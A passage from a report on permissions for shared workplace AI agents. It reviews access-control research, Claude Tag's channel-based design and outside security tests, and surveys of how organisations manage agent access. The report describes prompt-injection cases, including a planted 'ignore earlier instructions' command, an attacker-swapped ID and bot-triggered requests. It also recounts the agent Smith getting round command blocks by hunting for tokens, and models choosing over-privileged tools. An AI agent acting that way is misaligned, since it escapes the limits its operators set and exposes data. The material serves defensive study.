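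If Daniel requests the salaries, MiniScope prompts him to approve payroll-read, and he does. MiniScope then forwards the call with Daniel's credentials, and the payroll service rejects it. This protection comes from on-behalf-of access and would disappear if the company gave MiniScope a shared payroll login. Progent and MiniScope both calculate T, the task limit in the intersection rule. The user's rights, R(u), have to come from the services or from a central record such as Ibrahim and Li's graph.

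### Labels, paths and separate state for each user

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers hostile users as well as hostile documents. In a hypothetical example, a home assistant serves an owner and a guest. The owner asks it to read recent messages, and the guest's text in the same context contains a command to ignore earlier instructions and open the front door. This attack remained practical with SecAlign, a method that trains models to resist prompt injection.

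Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply whatever the agent or its user wants. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is, whether it returns personal data and whether its output is trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its rules. One of them is, in plain words:

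- **Path:** tool A → anything → tool B
- **Condition:** A returns unchecked outside material, and B writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity
- **Action:** block

If the assistant reads a supplier's web page on Maya's behalf and then tries to change a salary, this rule blocks the change. SEAgent applies the most specific matching rule and, unlike Progent, allows any call that no rule covers.

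With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, where 39.1% worked without protection, or on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. This is a strong result for correctly labelled tools, but Ji and colleagues had written the rules for the kinds of attack in the tests, and people had corrected the labels. When a model and people labelled the InjecAgent tools separately, they agreed least about sensitivity. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a browser tool that could lead users to phishing sites as low, while people rated it as moderate. A mistake like this can stop a rule from applying without anyone noticing.

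The rule checks took about 3 to 6 milliseconds. In 214 ordinary tasks they caused two false alarms, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia. SEAgent's memory added more delay because the system clears the agent's context after each round and a separate model picks which earlier entries to restore. In short tasks that needed one tool, this raised the average time from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. Accuracy fell from 74% to 50% in tasks with two tools, though it rose from 67% to 78% in tasks with three or more.

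SEAgent keeps a separate context, action history, information graph and memory for each user. Ji and colleagues argue that one user's session therefore can't affect another's, but they didn't test this. The argument works for the assistant's own memory but not for services that several people use. Daniel could put a hidden instruction in a shared file, and Maya's assistant could read it later. SEAgent's protection would then depend on the label of the tool that opened the file.

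Separate state also doesn't determine what each person may do. SEAgent's rule language has terms for agents, tools and databases but none for users, so an administrator can't use it to write a rule that bars only Daniel from payroll. Another tested rule stops an agent from sending any email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Under that rule, Maya couldn't have the assistant email the salaries to Priya, who is allowed to see them, unless someone added a condition on the recipient's address.

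### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to the data, as ADEPT did, so it suits the problem of controlling who receives information. If every record has a label listing the people who may read it, software can work out who may read a report that combines several records and check the recipients before the assistant sends it.

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, brought this approach to language-model agents. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program, while the other processes retrieved text and can't change the plan. CaMeL tracks where each value in the program came from and checks the value against a policy before a tool uses it. Fides labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness and updates the labels as the agent works. Shi and colleagues note that Fides needs someone to label the data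 sources in advance, and that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design.

Even when an agent's plan is fixed, an attacker can change a value the plan uses. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask CaMeL to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID, and CaMeL gave the wrong person access. A stricter policy could refuse any ID that comes from a message, but it would also refuse the owner's genuine request.

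Later systems combine data tracking with other limits. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which restricts where sensitive arguments may come from and sets budgets for calls. They also describe VIGIL, which checks the order of events and the flow of values across calls. Another system, Prudentia, shows the planner the policies and data labels in advance so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals.

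### How much unnecessary access the checks leave open

Attack tests can make a check look better than it is, because an attack also fails if the model ignores the planted instruction. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore presented checks with calls that the agent had never tried to make. They took AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and generated 10,471 tests, each offering a call that the task did or didn't need. Calls that could do more damage counted for more, from 1 for an unneeded read to 27 for an irreversible payment or an irreversible action affecting someone else. The main score is

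leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

The table gives results when Claude Sonnet 5 writes the rules or judges the calls. AC4A is an access-control system in which a model writes permissions once per task. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would approve each call. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, approves or blocks actions without asking the user.

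| Check | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without check → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| List of allowed tool names | 35.5% | 100% | not measured |

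Progent looks best overall because it didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, while CaMeL reduced it by about a quarter. However, CaMeL permitted 16 of AgentDojo's own 609 attacks, while Progent permitted 34. The leakage scores of the top four checks are too close to rank reliably. Auto mode was only slightly stricter than a plain list of the tools each task needs.

For example, in one task a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, which brings the rent to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct change but would also have let the agent set the rent to zero. CaMeL blocked both changes. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount.

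Progent does better as a task proceeds because it keeps narrowing its rules. When Sharma and colleagues froze its first set of rules, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%. They also repeated the tests with identical inputs, and each check gave the same verdict only 91–98% of the time. If a model writes new rules for each task, the same request can get different permissions on different days, even if the system enforces those rules consistently.

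These scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which calls a task needs. AgentDojo's built-in checks confirmed the labels for 27% of the tests, and Sharma and colleagues labelled the rest based on the required tools and reference solutions.

### A system built for several users

*Harness-MU*, from June 2026, first uses software to check a list of what each user may see. A model then drafts guidance on how to answer each user, such as to grant the request or to refuse and offer other help. A separate model call writes each user's reply without access to the other users' conversations. Finally, a program searches each reply for secret strings that its recipient may not see, and replaces any reply containing one with a fixed refusal.

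The system was tested on Muses-Bench with four models. The table compares each model's percentages when run alone and within Harness-MU, and gives its privacy score before the final search.

| Model | Privacy | Privacy before final search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 93.2 | 59.7 → 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 | 71.5 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 93.9 | 69.7 → 99.1 |
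| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 98.9 | 25.7 → 58.9 |

Harness-MU could hardly have scored below 100 on privacy, because the benchmark detects leaks by searching for the same strings that the system removes. Before Harness-MU removed those strings, its privacy scores were about the same as those of the unaided models. Separating the conversations therefore did little for privacy in this test, probably because some model calls serving unauthorised users still had the secret in their context. A company would do better to withhold the secret from those calls, because a string search can miss a paraphrase.

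The gain in utility is more meaningful. Three of the four models went from serving 60–72% of authorised users to about 99%, apparently because the software stated in each model call whether the user had permission. The size of the gain may depend on the test conditions, since Yang and colleagues measured a utility of 78.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own, compared with 59.7% here.

Harness-MU also helped models follow the right person's instructions when colleagues disagreed. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 31% to 78%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 87% to 97%. The system could run the benchmark's own format checks and revise a reply that failed, but this added only about 3 to 7 points. Most of GPT-4.1 nano's improvement came from working out, before any reply was written, whose instructions took priority. Yang and colleagues' simple gate had produced mixed results on the same kind of task.

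Writing a separate reply for each user takes many more model calls and tokens. Because the calls run in parallel, DeepSeek V4 Pro still finished 11% sooner than it did alone. All the users were simulated, and the list of permissions was always correct.

### Asking a person to approve

Many products ask the user to approve a request when no rule settles it. Zhu and colleagues found four common arrangements. Claude asked about every call to a custom MCP server, while OpenAI's Codex asked only about riskier actions, such as using the network. Connectors for services like Gmail usually ask once, when the user sets them up, and many custom agents never ask. Frequent questions give users more chances to catch a mistake but also cause decision fatigue, in which people stop considering each request.

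Several designs try to ask for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo runs, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, because the rest narrowed the agent's permissions or left them unchanged. For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found confirmation rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that adding finer limits to OAuth permissions, such as exact amounts and recipients, would bring back constant approval requests, because each call would still need a separate permission.

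Neither experiment measured how often people approve requests without reading them, which would require real users. Shi and colleagues did simulate the two extremes of automatic approval and careful review. When the system approved every change, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, and when a careful reviewer examined all the rules, none did. Approving every change did little harm in that test because the model drafting the rules rarely proposed a dangerous one. Attacks aimed directly at that model raised the success rate only slightly. A company that used a weaker model to draft its rules would depend more on the reviewer.

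Software can also learn to predict the user's answer. Adding a history of past decisions reduced Permission Assistant's leakage from 8.1% to 2.2%, but also made it refuse more of the calls that tasks needed. Sharma and colleagues built this history from the correct answers to other tasks in the same test, so real users' records would probably help less.

With a shared agent, the person making a request may have no authority to approve it. If Daniel wants Maya's payroll data, he can't approve the request himself, and the agent should ask someone responsible for payroll. Saved approvals also need to be tied to a particular user. SEAgent lets a user choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception to its rules. Those rules aren't on its list of what to keep separate for each user, so an exception that Maya creates could also apply to Daniel.

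### Harm that a correct check permits

These designs mostly check tool calls, but an assistant can also disclose information by answering in a shared channel. Progent excludes attacks on an agent's text output from its scope. To apply the recipients rule, a company would have to treat posting a reply as another tool call, with the channel's current members as its recipients.

Some tool calls can also bypass the checker. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its MCP servers, so the company doesn't have to change the agent's code, but then it can't check tools built into the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that enforce limits closer to where the agent's actions take effect, such as ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines MCP servers.

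Even complete coverage can't make up for rights that are too broad. Priya may need to look up only a few salaries a month to reconcile the ledger, but her payroll-read right covers every employee. If she asks the assistant to copy all the salaries into a spreadsheet, each call falls within her rights and the task she set.

A budget, such as 20 salary records a day, would catch this. Bounded Agents, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks budgets and past actions within a session and rejects forbidden combinations. If the limit reset with each session, Priya could continue in a new one, so the company would have to count her requests across sessions and every agent she uses.

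A budget wouldn't prevent harm caused by a single permitted choice. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks in which a seller manipulates an agent into preferring its product over other valid options. If Maya authorises the assistant to book any payroll training course under $500, a misleading course description could steer it to a poor one. The booking would satisfy every rule, and only someone who compared the courses would notice the problem.

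## What builders and testers of shared workplace agents found

Companies already run shared agents, and the people who build and test them disagree about whose permissions an agent should use. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 and tied its permissions to the Slack channel, not to the person asking. By December, the product was still in public beta and several of its rules had changed, so some outside tests describe a version that no longer exists.

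### Permissions that belong to a channel

Anthropic concluded that Claude needed its own accounts because on-behalf-of access is weak when the user has logged off or when several people steer a task. It reports that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so agents will do more of their work with no user present.

An administrator sets a baseline for the whole Slack workspace, which covers Claude's connections to other services, the code repositories it can use, its standing instructions and its skills (folders of instructions for specialised tasks). Every channel inherits the baseline, and the administrator can change it for individual channels. For example, Claude might have read-only access to the data warehouse in a general channel and write access in the data team's private one. Claude has one identity across all public channels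 and a separate one in each private channel. In the engineering channel, Claude can't open the legal team's documents unless an administrator has granted it access to them in that channel too.

Pluto Security, which tested the product in a live workspace, reports that channels inherit credentials and repositories differently. For credentials, the narrowest setting applies. A channel's read-only key replaces a workspace key that can write, and if the service rejects the read-only key, Claude doesn't try the other one. But a channel gets every repository granted to it, to its workspace or to the whole organisation, so an administrator can't reduce one channel's access by attaching a smaller set of repositories to it.

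Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that Anthropic creates for each thread without any of the company's keys in it. Claude's requests to services pass through a proxy at the edge of the network. As Anthropic describes it, the proxy checks each destination against the administrator's rules, then adds the right credential. Someone who tricks Claude into printing everything in its sandbox therefore gets no keys. But the proxy adds the same credential whoever made the request, so it doesn't limit who in the channel can benefit from that credential.

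One-to-one direct messages use the user's own Claude account and connectors, so Maya can ask about payroll there under her own permissions. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Anthropic recommended direct messages for personnel data. By December, the default settings Anthropic described let an employee who hasn't connected a Claude account use direct messages for up to seven days. Those conversations run under Claude's identity instead of the employee's, with the access that a new channel in the workspace would have. When Pluto Security tried direct messages without a connected account earlier, Claude refused to work until the user connected one.

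### Borrowed authority

Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member who can't open a repository can have Claude read it. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls this "authorization laundering". In his example, a product manager has Claude roll back a software release, which she couldn't do herself. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, but the objection follows from Anthropic's own description.

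One difference from Hardy's compiler is that a Claude Tag administrator decides what a channel can use, whereas nobody at Tymshare had decided that customers should be able to overwrite the billing file. The design is safe if administrators understand that each right they grant goes to everyone in the channel, including people who join later.

Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) compares the arrangement to the bots that companies already use to release software, which also act through one account for everybody. Tenable adds that the design also constrains users, because they can't bring their own privileges into the channel, and Claude can make changes only where an administrator has allowed them. The comparison works best when Claude's credentials are narrow, because Claude can combine any operations they permit, while a release bot can do only what its programmers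 wrote.

Tenable also reports that for services such as Google Drive, the channel uses the login of whichever administrator connected the service. Anthropic advises customers to create a dedicated account for Claude. If an administrator used her everyday login instead, everyone in the channel could use Claude to read anything she can open.

One of Anthropic's three replies to the objection is to advise administrators to fit a channel's access to its least-privileged member, which already left Maya, Daniel and Priya with access to almost nothing. The advice is even harder to follow in a public channel. In most workspaces anyone can join one, so the least-privileged member is in effect the least-privileged employee in the company.

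By default, anyone in a channel can give Claude instructions. On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic also lets administrators limit this by role, and Claude then treats messages from excluded people as background information. The restriction applies to a person everywhere, so it could stop Daniel from using Claude at all, but it couldn't keep him out of payroll while leaving him the code repository. For that, the company would need a private payroll channel without him. Every built-in role includes permission to use Claude Tag, so excluding someone who has an account requires a custom role.

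Claude's access does depend on who is present when a channel includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor. By default, Claude won't answer there. An administrator can instead let Claude answer while the guest is there, but without anything it inherited from the workspace. If a guest joins during a conversation, Claude restarts that conversation with the reduced access. This is a simple form of the recipients rule that distinguishes only between guests and everyone else. Claude Tag doesn't adjust its access when Daniel joins a channel where Maya and Priya discuss payroll.

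### Has the requester check shipped?

The third reply was that a check of the requester's own permissions was planned. In July, Tenable described this check as an optional addition and expected companies would also be able to rely on the user's permissions alone in a given channel. Borah wrote on 11 August that the check had not shipped.

In December, it still did not apply to shared connectors. Anthropic states that Claude can read and summarise a document for someone whose own account can't open it, if the channel's connector can.

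Anthropic did ship a different feature, which lets people use their own connectors in channels. Anthropic announced it on 24 September, according to Sébastien's notes on the product, *Claude Tag*. The first time a task needs one of Maya's connectors, Claude shows her a prompt that nobody else can see. She can refuse, allow the work, or allow it but review every result before Claude posts it. If she allows it, Claude works with her permissions in a session only she can open. If Daniel asks for something in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's access, never Maya's connectors.

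A company could use this feature to get much of what the intersection rule offers by leaving payroll out of the shared connectors. Every payroll request in a channel would then have to go through the requester's own account, so Daniel's request for the salaries would fail and Maya's would succeed.

Daniel could still see the March salaries if Maya approved posting them in a channel he reads. Before Claude posts a result that Maya hasn't chosen to review, an automatic screen looks for sensitive material, including pay records, and holds anything it flags for her approval. But the screen "doesn't consider whether other people in the channel have the same access you do". Personal connectors also don't work for scheduled tasks or for anything Claude starts by itself, so a payroll report that runs overnight would still need a shared account.

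Some tasks have no single requester whose permissions can be checked. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes one engineer posting a theory about a fault and another posting evidence. Claude combines the two messages and starts investigating, although neither engineer mentioned Claude. The planned check refers to the permissions of "the requesting user", but nobody requested this investigation. Limiting Claude to the permissions both engineers share would be safe but might not give it the access it needs to investigate. Claude currently uses the channel's own access.

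### What outside testers found

Pluto Security, Tenable and Tego AI all sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about agents. Tenable also has a partnership with Anthropic. Most of the three companies' findings concern features that worked as designed. Pluto Security, which ran the broadest tests, concluded that none of the risks it listed came from bypassing a control.

Pluto Security tested Claude Tag, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.8, using harmless data and accounts it owned. It first tried to make Claude read a private channel for someone who wasn't a member. Claude reported that it couldn't find the channel. Claude also refused a member who asked from outside the channel, even when the tester supplied the channel's internal identifier. Slack's private channels were therefore better protected than the connected services, to which everyone in a channel has the same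 access.

Memory was less well separated. A tester saved a fact in one public channel, and Claude repeated it word for word to a different user in another public channel, with a link to the original message. Later, Claude volunteered the fact when answering an open-ended question and mentioned that other people had been asking about it. A false statement about how the company works could spread in the same way. Claude refused to save a value described as an access code, but saved it once the tester described it as harmless.

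This behaviour matched the documentation at the time. The July version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* stated that all public channels shared memory automatically. By December, Anthropic had given each channel its own notes, alongside a separate set of workspace notes that Claude reads in every channel. This should reduce accidental sharing, but Claude can still save a fact from a public channel in the wrong set.

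Another change went the opposite way. In July, if a company made a private channel public, Claude no longer used the notes it had saved while the channel was private in new conversations there. As of December, those notes stay with the channel and Claude keeps reading them, so a company should have someone check them before it makes an old HR channel public.

Pluto Security also tested routines, which are tasks Claude runs on a schedule. One member created a daily routine with a single sentence, and nobody had to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a routine continues if its creator leaves the organisation but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. It runs with the channel's permissions, so the creator's departure doesn't change what it can do. This is useful for a report the whole team depends on, but it may leave nobody responsible for the routine. Any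 channel member can list, change or disable the channel's routines.

The logs left out important activity. Anthropic offers administrators an hourly export of Claude's network requests. Pluto Security found that the export identified the Slack user and thread for a direct request from a person, but showed nothing when Claude created an issue on GitHub. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* confirmed in July that the export left out MCP traffic and traffic from Git, the system that manages code changes. Pluto Security also reported that the list of scheduled work didn't name a routine's creator, although according to Anthropic's July instructions, the name appeared in a details window.

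By December, Anthropic had stopped listing those exclusions but warned that any request might be missing from the export. Enterprise customers can now read session transcripts that include each tool call and its result, if they have turned on Anthropic's interface for compliance data. There is still no log that lists every action with the person who asked for it, so an investigator has to match the service's own log, which names Claude's account, with the Slack thread.

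Prompt injection did not succeed in Pluto Security's tests. The testers planted instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and a repository's documentation, and Claude refused them all. In a subtler test, a repository's guide told users to include system settings in any bug report. Claude filed the report but removed the settings. It followed a harmless formatting convention from a configuration file it loads automatically, but refused conventions that told it to post messages elsewhere. Pluto Security tried only a few attacks and warned that a model may behave differently next time. A block on unapproved web addresses, which runs outside the model, also worked on both routes the testers tried.

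Testers disagree about whether a bot can give Claude instructions. Tego AI (2026) reported that automated messages containing the text "@Claude" made it fetch internal information, publish it in Slack and then delete the original. Anthropic disputed that such messages start a session under the default settings, and classified the report as informative. Pluto Security had found that Claude ignored messages posted by bots. According to Anthropic's December documentation, however, Claude can reply to a bot's post that mentions it, except in channels shared with another company. This applies even when the company has restricted which people may use Claude. The documentation doesn't settle what happened in July, but a company should now assume that a bot can give Claude instructions. An outsider who can influence a bot's posts, for example through a public feedback form, might then be able to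 do so too.

Tenable's disclosure didn't lead to a repair, and both companies treated the matter as a design that administrators might misunderstand rather than a flaw. Tenable reported its concerns on 30 June, and Anthropic replied the same day, clarifying how access works. Two days later, Anthropic confirmed it had passed on Tenable's suggestions about the setup process and documentation.

### Why per-user access was hard to build

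In *We built an org-wide AI agent in 4 days*, Shamun describes what can go wrong when a shared agent uses each person's own access. His company, daily.dev, runs a news platform for software developers. Two people built the company's agent, Smith, mostly by directing Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Employees message Smith in Slack to query databases, moderate content and run scheduled jobs.

Smith had three levels of GitHub access. By default, it used a shared read-only token. A second token let it write to its own notes. An employee could also link a GitHub account, which gave Smith that person's access. The plan was sensible, but it took ten consecutive fixes to make it work.

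The main difficulty was that everyone's requests ran in the same process. Smith sometimes ran a command to check whether it was logged in to GitHub, and this changed a setting that the next user's session depended on. Tokens also carried over between requests. A leftover shared read-only token gave the next user less access than they were entitled to, and a leftover write token from the previous user could give them more. Daily.dev fixed this by supplying credentials separately for each request and giving Smith a dedicated tool for checking its access.

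The team also blocked the commands that had caused trouble, but Smith found others. It searched its environment for tokens, tried uploading code, and wrote short scripts to read the same information. The team added a new block each time, and Shamun doubts the list of blocks will ever be complete.

The blocks also interfered with his article about them. Smith was helping to write it, and the filter blocked the file from saving because the draft quoted some forbidden commands. When the team tried another way to save it, the system ran the quoted commands instead of saving them as text, and copied real environment settings into the draft. The team noticed immediately.

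Smith handled other secrets more carefully. Before using a stored password, software checks whether the requester is allowed to use it. The system then supplies the password to the command and replaces any copy in the output before the model reads it. The replacement only works on exact copies, so a command that encoded the password first could still let the encoded version reach the model.

Smith's problems explain part of the appeal of Anthropic's design. Each channel has one set of credentials, so there is no personal token to leak from one user to the next. But an agent can also give users their own access without running them all in one process. Claude Tag's personal connectors run in a separate session for each requester, and its proxy keeps the company's keys out of the sandbox, so Smith's searches there would not have found them.

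Other Slack products avoid the problem by always acting as the person who gives the command. According to Tenable, Slack's own GitHub app uses each person's GitHub login and shows only what that person may see, and Slack's Jira and Asana apps work the same way. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes a similar arrangement for another Anthropic product, Claude Code in Slack, which does programming tasks under the requester's account.

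| Product | Access used for a request in a channel | Can people exceed their own access? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag, shared connectors | The channel's | Yes |
| Claude Tag, personal connectors | The requester's | No |
| Claude Code in Slack | The requester's | No |
| Slack's GitHub app | The requester's | No |
| Smith, for GitHub | The requester's if linked, otherwise a shared read-only token | Possibly, for reading |

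The last column describes how each design behaves when it works correctly. Smith's early versions show that software can give one user another user's token even when the design is correct.

### How permissions grow

An agent's access can start out reasonable and become excessive within a few months. In July 2026, Microsoft described how this usually happens. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because this is quick and the first task needs nothing more. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, it grants a wider role than the agent needs instead of redesigning the original one. Few teams go back to narrow it.

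Each capability added to a shared agent affects every user. Suppose the finance team connects the assistant to the ledger so it can find mismatched invoices, and later lets it correct them. If the assistant uses one set of permissions for everyone, Maya and Daniel can now have it edit the ledger too, even though the finance team added that capability for Priya.

Microsoft also warns about the combined effect of an agent's connections. An agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code may look safe to the four people who each approved one connection. Together, the connections let it link information and carry out sequences of actions that nobody considered as a whole. Microsoft gives no data on how often any of this happens, and it sells tools for managing agents' identities. But Daily.dev's agent, Smith, grew in much the same way. The company built it to answer questions about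 data and was soon using it to remove spam every night.

Anthropic reports in one article that the teams that benefit most from Claude Tag give it generous access from the start and reduce it later. But the same article recommends starting with basic access in a few channels, reading the logs and adding one permission at a time. The second approach is safer for a company whose staff have different permissions, because people quickly report missing access but rarely complain about access they don't need.

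### Permissions granted and permissions used

Measurements of human access suggest how much unneeded access an agent might inherit. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cyera, examined 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion application permissions, an average of 1,500 each. Over 90 days, they used 4% of those permissions, or about 60 per worker. Workers opened 9% of the sensitive data available to them, and 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

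Both companies sell products that address this problem. Also, 90 days is too short to catch some legitimate needs, such as Maya's right to close the payroll year, which she might use only once a year. Inactive users also lower the average. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* gives a figure of 17% for users who took any action. Even so, most of the access went unused. This is a problem for on-behalf-of agents as well as shared accounts, because an agent limited to Maya's permissions can still do everything she is allowed to do but never does.

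Software accounts also seem to have too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. These workflows resemble agents more than employees do, but they follow fixed scripts. None of these studies measured how much of their access deployed shared agents use.

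Agents sometimes use more access than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models a choice of tools, including one with limited privileges that was enough for the task. Six models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models also moved to more powerful tools after repeated failures. An assistant that keeps getting errors from a read-only payroll tool might therefore try one that can also change salaries, if an administrator has left both available.

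Skills can add to the problem because they tell an agent which actions to take. *SkillScope* (2026) examined published skills and found thousands that directed agents to do more than the task required. Most of the excess came from the skills' written instructions, so a scan of their code alone would miss it. Smith wrote all of its roughly 25 skills during conversations with employees. Shamun says the company hasn't checked them carefully.

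## What organisations report in surveys about their agents' access

Estimates of how many companies run their agents on shared logins come from surveys, because product tests can't measure this. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports their answers on how an agent's identity is "typically represented when it performs an action".

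| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity (an account for a piece of running software) | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174% because respondents could choose more than one. For example, a company might run a coding agent under each developer's login and a support agent on a shared account. If the unsure respondents chose nothing else, the remaining 88% chose an average of 1.8 answers each. The share of companies using a shared account, a human identity or both could be from 43% to 74%.

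These are percentages of companies, not agents. A company with 500 agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account counts toward both the 43% and the 36%, so the report's data don't support its heading that "most AI agents" borrow an identity.

Shared accounts look much rarer in the same survey's question about how an agent's access is typically determined, where only 11% named one. Predefined rules came first with 25%, followed by the permissions of the person making the request (23%) and the agent's own permissions (18%). Another 16% were unsure, and 4% said nobody had explicitly limited the access. These answers total 97%, so each respondent apparently gave one. None of the answers describes the intersection rule, so a company that checks both the requester's and the agent's permissions would have had to pick one.

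Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) is a newer survey of 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives, with data finalised in June. It found that 21% govern agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and that a quarter treat agents exactly as they treat people. The 21% falls between the earlier estimates of 11% and 43%. The three differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions. In a random sample of 228, chance would move the 43% by only about 6 points either way.

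### How many agents companies have

In autumn 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance ran a survey for Strata Identity, another seller of identity software. According to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, 58% of the 285 respondents estimated that their organisation had one to 100 agents. Many of those estimates must have been rough. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% had a real-time register of their agents and another 32% had records that weren't kept in real time. The rest planned to build a register, had none or didn't know.

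In June 2026, 47% of the security chiefs in Okta's survey were confident that they could identify all their agents, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could. Three months earlier, Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), produced with the same research firm, had reported that 90% of 292 executives were confident in their "visibility into AI tools being used across your organization".

The March and June results probably differ because different people answered different questions, not because visibility collapsed in three months. The March group included chief executives and technology chiefs, who were asked about AI tools in general. The June group worked in security and had to consider every agent. There is also reason to doubt the executives' answers, because 52% of the 492 office workers in the March survey admitted using AI tools without approval.

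Automated counts can be much higher than a company's own. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, describes a large company that had approved 300 agents. When it turned on a discovery tool from the security company CrowdStrike in August, the tool found 18,000 on its computers. CrowdStrike's president presented this case at the launch of a related product, so the company is unlikely to be a typical customer. The total also depends on what the tool counts. If it counts every employee's copy of a coding assistant as an agent, a large company can have thousands of agents even if none are shared.

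### Who owns them

Responsibility for agents' access is spread across departments. In Baron's results, security teams led in 28% of organisations, development or engineering in 21% and IT in 19%. Only 9% named the team that manages identities, and another 9% had no clear owner. In the survey for Strata Identity (2026), the figures were 39% for security, 32% for IT and 13% for AI teams. Both surveys report results by department, so they don't show whether a particular person is responsible for each agent.

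Baron also reports who companies hold responsible when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT was the most common answer at 28%, followed by developers at 25% and business or product owners at 18%, while 15% were unsure. Only 6% named the user who started the task, so if Daniel's request led the shared assistant to damage the ledger, few of these companies would hold him mainly responsible.

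ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff that sells no access software, ran a much larger poll of more than 3,400 people. When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, 28% named the board or executives and 20% didn't know. ISACA does sell training and certificates in AI governance, and its question covered all AI systems, including those that take no actions. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the confusion about ownership to vendors' questions.

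### Telling an agent's action from a person's

People have repeated one widely quoted survey finding in increasingly strong terms. Baron found that 32% of organisations said they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The other 68% gave a weaker answer or were unsure. The press release for the survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), dropped the word "very". By November, Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reported that 68% "cannot reliably tell" the two apart in logs. Stojan took this from a research note that describes itself as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and advised readers to treat the note with caution.

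In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the "underlying context or initiator", although only 25% strongly agreed. That wording is loose enough that a company could agree if it knew a scheduled job had started the agent but not who created the job. The Strata survey used a stricter measure. In it, 28% said they could trace actions to a human or system in every environment where their agents ran, and another 46% said they could in some environments.

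*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The figures don't separate agents with one user from shared agents. A company might know that its shared assistant opened payroll but not which user asked it to.

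### Whether anyone reviews the access

The surveys offer only indirect evidence about access reviews. In Okta's June survey, 81% of security chiefs were concerned about excessive AI access that nobody properly reviews, but this doesn't show how many reviews take place. Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that monitoring of agents was largely periodic (59%) and that procedures for retiring them were weak. In Delinea's *Identity Security Report 2026* (2026), 82% of organisations were very confident that they could find the software accounts with access to their production systems, but fewer than a third checked those accounts' use or access patterns in real time.

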